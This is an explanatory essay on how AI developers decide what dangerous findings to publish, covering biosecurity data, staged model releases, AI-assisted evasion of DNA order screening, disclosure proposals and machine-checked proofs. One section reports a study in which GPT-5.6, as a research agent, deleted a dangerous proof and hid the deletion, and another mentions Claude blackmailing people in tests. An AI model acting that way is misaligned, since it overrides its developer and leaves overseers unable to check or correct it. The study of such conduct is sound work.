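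A training technique that makes models both safer and more capable is harder to assess. Suppose a developer teaches a model to check its own reasoning, and the model then makes fewer false statements but also gets better at long hacking tasks. Other AI developers are the people most able to use the technique. They already have nearly everything they need to do so and might discover it themselves within months, but they would also use it to make their models safer. The technique doesn't expose a flaw, so publication can't be delayed until one is fixed.

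Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis is less useful here because it mainly covers deliberate misuse and leaves out wider effects such as military instability. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to careless use, where researchers may be able to fix the technology before publishing. They also point out that knowledge often transfers between defence and attack. For example, someone can study a published detection system to learn how to evade it. The developer could measure how much the technique improves safety and how much it improves dangerous skills, and publish if the safety gain is large and the gain in dangerous skills is small. If both are large, the decision depends on whether the developer thinks faster progress is itself dangerous, which the developer cannot settle with the five questions.

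### How much dual-use biology is already public

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to find out how much dual-use material biologists already post online. They collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post work before peer review. They then searched for the names of dangerous organisms, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to score the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might make a pathogen more harmful. Of these, 232 papers averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. If the other 1,361 papers are similar, about 1% of the whole collection would score that high.

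As a check, the researchers scored 500 random papers that the keyword search had excluded. These averaged 0.02 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 for the main group, so the method can at least separate relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But when a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the main group, the average was only 0.19, so the number of papers judged worrying evidently depends a good deal on which model scores them. GPT-4.1's repeated scores were also least consistent on whether a paper described how to make or weaponise an agent, the details an assessor most needs to know about.

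Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure real misuse or anyone's ability to carry it out. They read no full texts, where the detailed methods would be, and had no large-scale check by human experts. One of the papers that scored above 3 was about how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which is a legitimate question for public health. The study shows that material related to dangerous biology is easy to find, but that is only a small part of the assessment. An editor would also need to know what a reader of these papers would still lack, and whether anyone could use them to build a defence.

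A group of biologists and policy researchers would restrict some data and leave most papers alone. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for classifying data about pathogens. They are concerned with data that would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus. Most biological data would stay open, with protection only for a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the proposal, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which compares the suggested controls to those on health records.

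The case for acting early is that nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. Good datasets are scarce, so controls would plausibly slow attackers down, although they would do nothing about data that is already public. Outbreaks are the hardest problem for the proposal, because scientists tracking a new virus need to share data about its most transmissible variants within days, and the controls would cover this kind of data. A workable system would need an exception that takes effect quickly, without waiting for a committee to meet.

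### The case against restriction

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to information hazards was to carry on as if they did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status from it and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz argued that a country that is open in peacetime ends up stronger, even in purely military terms. An AI company has a similar bias, since withholding a finding as too dangerous to publish also keeps it from competitors.

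Withholding findings also creates what Bostrom calls a norm hazard. Scientists' habit of truthfully reporting what they find is valuable and fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next one easier. A developer that gets used to withholding dangerous results may find reasons to withhold embarrassing ones.

Restriction may also fail. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI seems to have been more cautious in private. Free Press Journal describes reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop asking the company's models cryptography questions, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, OpenAI has reduced its risk of causing a disaster, but also its chance of being the first to warn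 of one.

These objections are strong against broad or permanent secrecy, but much weaker against a developer that withholds one method for a stated period, lets an outsider review the decision, and publishes the rest. Goldwasser's point supports looking for weaknesses early, which a developer can do without publishing a working attack.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it, so the most optimistic one can end up deciding for everybody, even when they all want to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

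In their model, each holder estimates the value of publishing, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so that publishing would do harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication to be worthwhile. With N holders acting independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

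1 − 0.84^N

which is about 50% for four holders and 82% for ten. None of them has to be reckless or biased.

Discussion among the holders can help, but people with all the facts may still disagree, and sharing the facts may itself be dangerous. A holder can also be more cautious when acting alone. Before publishing, it should ask what would follow if everyone else had examined the finding and decided not to publish. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial findings are equally common, two holders do best if each publishes only when its estimate is above 0.54, and four do best if each publishes only when its estimate reaches 1. When a developer is tempted to publish because someone else soon will, Shevlane and Dafoe similarly recommend that it ignore this possibility and ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

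The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of five departments in a company can veto publication, the most pessimistic one decides, and the company will withhold too much.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that people who act without general consent have mostly done good, and it points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. One of their cases is disputable. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine the *Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments are thought to have known and kept secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that everyone with the information wants the common good, but a dissenter who suspects the others of protecting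 themselves has less reason to defer to them. The advice to conform is therefore better for a team of researchers who trust each other than for a whistleblower.

### When an AI agent makes the discovery

All of this assumes that a person knows about the finding. Developers now let AI agents do research with little supervision, and an agent may decide for itself what to report. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested this in November with four models. The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organisation in a single message, and they mentioned that such reports often leaked to the military.

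Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three ordinary ones from mathematics, biology or physics. Five of the eight main findings in each field were dual-use, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. No finding was labeled dangerous, so the model had to work out which ones were.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs, it both deleted the result and left the finding out. In one run, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read some routine files, and reported only the ordinary results. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and they always said so when they did.

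The scenario pushed the models towards secrecy. Withholding a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime does defenders little harm, because others are unlikely to find it independently. The PHP flaws were different, since two firms found them at about the same time. The agent also had no private way to warn defenders, because the only message it could send was likely to leak. The discoveries were fictional, and a model that suspected this may have behaved differently than it would with a real result. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.6 would hide a discovery in a real laboratory.

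The difference between the models matters more, because all four faced the same scenario. An agent that deletes a result and says so has overridden its developer, but the developer knows something is missing and can investigate. Because GPT-5.6 hid the deletion, nobody could warn defenders or ask whether the finding was dangerous.

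## Deciding how much to release, and to whom

Between publishing everything and saying nothing, a developer has several options. The table lists six, from the most open to the least.

| Option | Defenders learn | Rivals learn | Attackers learn | How far outsiders can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper with code | Everything, at once | The method, ready to reuse | The method and a working tool | Fully, if they have the skill and the computers |
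| Delayed paper | Everything, but later, unless someone warns them privately | The method, some months later | The method, ideally after a fix | Not at all until publication, then as for a full paper |
| Results without methods | That a problem exists, and roughly where | That the result is achievable | That the result is achievable, and where to look | Hardly at all, unless the result is checkable in itself, like a proof |
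| Access for vetted users | The details, if the developer approves them | What the public summary reveals | What the public summary reveals, unless they pass the vetting or steal the rest | Approved users can test it; others have to trust them |
| Private report to government | Whatever officials pass on | Nothing, unless it leaks | Nothing, unless it leaks | Only officials can check |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing, unless they notice the silence | Nothing, unless they find it themselves | There is no claim to check |

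Developers often combine different levels of access. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic published a system card for everyone but limited the model itself to partners in its Project Glasswing programme. Generally, the more details a developer withholds, the fewer outsiders can check its claim. Vetted access eases this conflict, but only if the vetting excludes attackers without also excluding critics.

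A developer that delays a paper also has to decide when the delay ends. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, describes several ways to do this. In a timed release, the developer announces the date in advance. In an evented release, it waits for an event, such as a rival coming close to publishing similar work. Outsiders can hold a developer to a date, but the date may arrive before a fix is ready. Waiting for an event avoids that problem, but a developer that would rather not publish can keep saying it is too early.

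### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes the first steps in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI released a version with 117 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. In May it released one with 345 million and said it would share two larger versions with partners working on countermeasures. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

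OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest many criminals, so these findings don't show that releasing it in stages prevented harm.

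The staged release also depended on other people's restraint. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the full model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind to help establish a norm of caution. The start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter model on the grounds that models of that size were already public. Each stage of OpenAI's release therefore gave other developers a reason to release models of the same size.

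In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work and to make it normal to discuss the consequences. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who pointed out possible harms. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers. These steps improve how people decide, but they do not specify what to withhold. They also miss developers who never submit a paper. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, quoted in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), said that many people building AI tools for biology post their models and results on their own websites.

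OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Customers could check much of what OpenAI said about GPT-4's abilities by using it, but they could not tell which reason mattered more. Crootof had warned of this "pretext problem", in which a company exaggerates a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She suggested that developers describe what their systems can do and explain what they are withholding, so others can judge whether the explanation is plausible.

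### What the companies publish now

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates tighter limits on what staff could publish at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI to about 2022, when the companies began to sell products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported new limits at Google DeepMind. These included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

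Former researchers also said that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might make Gemini, Google's main AI model, look worse than its rivals. Withholding such papers would do more damage than the embargo, which only delays publication. If a company tends to drop unflattering results, its published papers give too favourable a picture, and outsiders cannot correct for it.

Companies have also been slow to publish safety results they had promised. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other developers committed to reporting publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google's overdue account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, was only a six-page model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports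 that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models were now the least transparent, especially about training.

Companies now limit access to some of their most capable models to vetted users. OpenAI did so in 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) groups it with Claude Mythos as part of a wider trend, which raises the question of who should govern access. Approved biologists can find out whether GPT-Rosalind is useful without learning how OpenAI built it. But if the company alone decides who qualifies, it can turn away researchers likely to criticise the model, and outsiders may never know.

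Employment contracts can keep researchers quiet even after they leave. In October 2026 two people who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work drew attention to a clause that barred them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. In November Google said it had dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but existing contracts stayed the same. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to health and safety. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but feared it would still intimidate colleagues.

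Withholding a model does not in itself make it safe. Anthropic made this point in reply to a November 2026 Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely. Inc. Russia, which summarised the report, pointed out that outsiders cannot assess the staff's doubts because the models' characteristics are secret.

### The Paraphrase Project

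A project at Microsoft is the most detailed public example of researchers deciding what to withhold. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, found that freely available AI tools might help someone get round a safeguard against biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order against known dangerous sequences. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Horvitz and Wittmann had AI tools rewrite the sequence of ricin, a poisonous protein, thousands of times while trying to preserve its shape. The screening software at two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed the rewritten versions.

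Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how a team treated a weakness in screening software like a newly discovered software flaw, working confidentially for ten months with manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and officials. The team extended its test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins), and the suppliers improved their software. In about July 2024 the team told an industry consortium about the weakness and where to get the updates. It posted a first version of its paper that December, and *Science* published the final version in October 2025.

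Nobody made the rewritten toxins in a laboratory, so the team had only computer predictions of which ones might still be poisonous. This made it hard to say how dangerous the details were, and the experts they consulted gave contradictory advice. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that the reviewers with the least tolerance for risk could have outsized influence, because authors remove material until every reviewer is satisfied. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person least worried about a risk decides for everyone.

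Peer reviewers at *Science* then pushed the other way and asked for some of the sensitive details. The authors restored a lot of information that they had left out of the first version. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that they asked of each item whether publishing it would add to the risk, given what people could already do with public tools. They ended up withholding three kinds of material:

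- the rewritten protein sequences;
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught;
- the code that ran the whole process.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit that employs Alexanian, controls access to all three. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and an expert committee reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply. Microsoft provided an endowment so that the arrangement would outlast the project. The arrangement also includes rules for making material public once the risk subsides and for transferring it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

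A qualified scientist can therefore rerun the work, which is a much better check than relying on Microsoft's assurances. The protection is modest. It mainly hinders less skilled people, because a skilled attacker could build a similar process from open-source tools, as the team did. Publishing more data also made the warning more persuasive. Alexanian said protein designers who had read many vague papers about AI and biosecurity found this one more convincing because it contained evidence.

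Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the arrangement again for a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 sequences, most of them rewritten, into short fragments, as a buyer might to avoid detection. Two of the four updated programs reliably caught fragments just 50 DNA letters long, and newer versions of the other two improved. The public article describes in general terms where detection begins to fail, but IBBIS holds the fragments. Wittmann and colleagues judge that current design tools largely cannot produce the very different sequences that would defeat the software.

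### A proposed clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Horvitz could reach biosecurity officials through his earlier work with the White House, but a student who made the same discovery might not know whom to tell. The Partnership on AI sees this as the main obstacle to copying the software industry's disclosure practice. Someone who finds a software flaw can usually notify the software's owner, but it is unclear whom to warn about a tool for making realistic fake videos.

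O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a permanent system for the United States. "Finders", such as AI developers and independent researchers, would report evidence of a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", mostly government agencies but also AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and others able to respond. This would happen before the public heard of the capability, to give defenders as much time as possible.

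In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking. The government and the developer then use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in 2026, although it chose the partners itself.

O'Brien and colleagues identify four gaps that such a system would have to deal with:

| Gap | What is missing | Proposed remedy |
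|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliable tests, and agreement on which capabilities are dangerous | Money for government testing; the proposal otherwise assumes that tests will improve |
| Reporting | Reasons for finders to tell the government | Stronger reporting requirements, legal clarity, and procedures at companies for receiving outsiders' reports |
| Coordination | A way for the whole government to use the information it receives | A single coordinator, chosen by Congress |
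| Defence | An agency clearly responsible for each risk, especially new ones such as deception by AI | A lead agency and a working group for each area |

The evaluation gap is the hardest problem, because a reporting duty works badly if nobody can say what to report. Companies afraid of liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might stay silent because they doubt that the law would protect them. The proposal was meant to build on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A central store of unpublished dangerous findings would attract spies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also covers only American companies, law and agencies. Still, the proposal would help people who lack Horvitz's contacts, and a coordinator could be useful even if all reports were voluntary.

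### Openness by default

Gitter argues that scientists should publish openly unless there is a very specific need to control access. The usual reason is that other researchers find errors, repeat experiments and build defences that the original team would not have thought of. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council likewise advised against restricting genome data, even for possible bioterror agents. Russo, in *NRC wants genome data unfettered*, quotes the committee's chair, Stanley Falkow, as saying that free exchange among scientists had much more to offer than restriction or registration.

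Supporters of restriction can reply that a few dozen well-chosen reviewers would find most of the errors without informing every attacker. The committee also wrote long before anyone could train an AI model to design proteins from such data. But whoever chooses the reviewers may not know the people best placed to build a defence, and is most likely to overlook scientists with less money and fewer connections.

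Restriction can also concentrate power, because a company that keeps its methods secret may keep their benefits too. Publication spreads knowledge more widely, although only a few companies can afford the computers to apply it at the largest scale. Releasing a trained model helps everybody else more, but the developer cannot undo it. Crootof accepts that this irreversibility favours caution, but warns that the argument, taken to its limit, could paralyse research. Even a narrow restriction has drawbacks. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM-3, which made the model less useful to scientists who study viruses and develop vaccines.

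Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how openness would affect competition between developers. He expected its short-term effects to be mostly good, but worried that openness about source code and scientific methods might leave developers level with each other just as AI became very powerful. For example, a developer that is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe can finish that work and still be in front. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to three months, it has to choose between finishing the safety work and staying in front.

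However, secrecy can also make a race worse, because rivals who cannot see each other's progress may assume the worst and hurry. A secret lead also helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, which outsiders cannot verify. Bostrom's argument therefore supports secrecy about methods only when there is good reason to trust the leading developer. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was plausibly good in both the short and long term.

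### Safety research behind closed doors

Companies do not publish all their safety research. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research*, a 2025 essay, collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without also publishing a solution. Two senior people at Anthropic described a more open approach, in which researchers were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's value against the effort of writing it. One of them said in 2023 that the policy was to publish safety research even when it hurt the company commercially.

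This evidence comes from a handful of conversations, and the essay itself suggests that most unpublished work stays unpublished because researchers lack time or the results are unremarkable. Companies do have other motives for withholding findings, since safety can be a selling point and disclosure can be embarrassing. Anthropic received hostile press coverage after it reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, while competitors that published nothing of the kind avoided it. A 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that makers of self-driving cars were similarly reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

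When a company withholds details of an attack, other people lose some knowledge but may be safer. If it withholds a way to make models safer, its rivals keep building powerful systems without it, and other researchers waste time repeating the work. The public bears most of the resulting risk, so the company has too little reason to share.

Often, though, the same technique improves both safety and capability. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions. It also made chatbots commercially successful, which paid for more powerful models. Sharing such work privately among developers, perhaps through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, would spread the safety benefits without public embarrassment, but it would also give rivals the capability gains, and independent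 researchers would still not have access to the work.

### What governments can forbid

Under the First Amendment, US courts rarely let the government block researchers from publishing in advance. The main exception is information about the design of nuclear weapons, which the law treats as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 a judge relied on that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so higher courts never decided whether the law was constitutional.

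US export rules mostly exempt published research. The Commerce Department does not control technology that is freely available to the public, or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, though it keeps some control over encryption software. Even a January 2025 rule on exporting the most advanced AI models, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, exempted models whose developers had published them. If a withheld method is on the control list, a developer may therefore need a licence to show it to one vetted foreign researcher, but not to publish it.

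US courts have not fully settled how far the government can restrict the publication of encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 but later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

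The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is stricter but applies to patent applications. If a defence agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for an encryption device. His university protested, and officials lifted the order within months. A developer that never applies for a patent largely avoids this law.

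The NSA had few ways to compel researchers, so it turned to persuasion. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society to warn that publishing work on cryptography might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford University, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented his group's papers anyway. The Justice Department advised in 1978 that using those rules to stop such publications would be unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked universities for help, and the American Council on Education set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended, over the dissent of its member Davida, that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which the researchers were free to reject.

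The arrangement avoided a fight in court, and academic cryptography flourished. But it relied on researchers willing to cooperate and an agency that asked for little. Suspending research, as the NSA reportedly requested, would burden an AI company much more than making a few changes to a paper, and the company can refuse unless a law or contract supports the request.

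## Showing capability through proofs and test scores anyone can check

A developer that cannot safely publish its model's most striking findings can demonstrate the model's ability on other problems. The ideal problem has an answer that is hard to find, easy to check and harmless to publish. Most open problems in pure mathematics qualify, although a fast method for factoring large numbers could be harmful to publish. These problems are also fair tests because mathematicians stated them long before any company had a model to promote.

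Outsiders can check a proof only if the developer publishes it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so no one else could check the claim.

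### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Few people can check hundreds of pages of mathematics by hand, so developers increasingly publish a machine-checked proof as well. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however hard the proof is to read. Lean lets authors type "sorry" in place of a missing step, so readers can search for gaps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten proofs from August contain no such gaps.

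Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant to prove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless author might write that for every such number there are two numbers which, if both are prime, add up to it. This is trivially true, because one can always pick 4 and 4, which are not prime, so the condition does not apply. Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open. A specialist therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, but can skip the proof. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, had AI write 18 of the statements in its collection of 68 open problems in Lean, and warned that they might contain errors.

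OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow shows why the wording matters. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, while under C and D, it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D, with a Lean version. The fluid starts at rest, and the force produces a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit, though its energy stays finite.

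Scientific American pointed out that this solves the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined the problem without the outside force. Lean could not settle the disagreement over whether the official question was the right one. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month.

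Readers also need to know whether the code and the paper contain the same argument. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code and paper do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI told reporters that its models might have found two different proofs. The theorem holds either way, but the machine check does not verify the argument in the paper, which people are trying to learn from.

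Some mathematical claims are almost impossible to test without a proof. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the ordinary method. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published methods that bring it as close to 2.25 as anyone likes, and on 24 November it proved that no method can go lower. Multiplying two matrices exactly takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, compared with a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method.

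Outsiders can test a fast method by running it, but running programs cannot show that no faster method exists. OpenAI's model proved this for matrix multiplication by contradiction. It showed that a faster method would shrink the circuits for another task, checking several lists for repeated entries, below the smallest size that can work.

The Lean version also helps readers choose between rival claims. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun says the best exponent is 2. This contradicts OpenAI's claim, so Sun can be right only if there is a fault in OpenAI's definitions or in Lean itself.

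Here too the code and the paper differ slightly. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* notes that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the paper allows it. The difference is minor, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division gives no advantage in this kind of calculation for number systems such as the real numbers. But a reader who saw only "verified in Lean" would not know about the difference.

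A correct proof may also contain more than its publisher realises. While reading the matrix paper, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that an intermediate step resolved a different question, open since the early 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to detect repeated entries in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result and that Zamir could not tell whether anyone there had noticed it. The result was harmless, but in a field closer to cryptography, a developer that releases long proofs nobody has read could disclose a dual-use finding without knowing it.

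Publishing proofs without a machine check is riskier. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error, which Lean would have caught, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. Readers should give the checked results much more weight than the rest.

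### Who helped, what it cost and how often it failed

A proof alone does not show how much of the work an AI did, so readers depend on the developer's account. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents and also set them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and switched to a newer version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours on the Lean version of the proof.

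People therefore chose the problem, decided where to concentrate effort and shared ideas between groups, while the agents did the mathematics. OpenAI's October results needed less management. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders cannot see how much help each prompt contained.

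Cost figures can mislead if a developer does not explain what they include. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models generate, across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated on his blog that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes problem accounted for about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price. That fits the "several million dollars" that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, estimated in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. None of these figures includes training the model or paying the staff.

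The cost of a proof also includes failed attempts. When OpenAI put the price of its August proofs at about $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 100 problems to get ten proofs, each proof would have cost $20,000. The failure rate also affects how far a customer or a government can rely on the model to solve the next problem, though it doesn't make the existing proofs any less correct.

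OpenAI has since disclosed that it gave the October model about 4,000 problems, so it published roughly one group of results for every 11 problems. This ratio is still not a success rate, because the company published only the results it considered significant. OpenAI also acknowledged that some of its earlier answers to First Proof, a challenge made up of research problems, were the best of several attempts, chosen by people.

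### Where the idea came from

Lean does not check whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the list's editor had missed. The results of August 2026 were new, but Scientific American found that the key step in one of them combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's first announcement did not seem to acknowledge this earlier work.

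The Navier–Stokes proof also built on earlier work. By 2023 the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under an irregular outside force. The remaining difficulty was to make the force smooth. The European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy, and OpenAI's paper cites their work.

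Whether OpenAI also benefited from unpublished work is in dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent a year extending the Madrid strategy with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours, which it later traced to the pair. It had its Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September.

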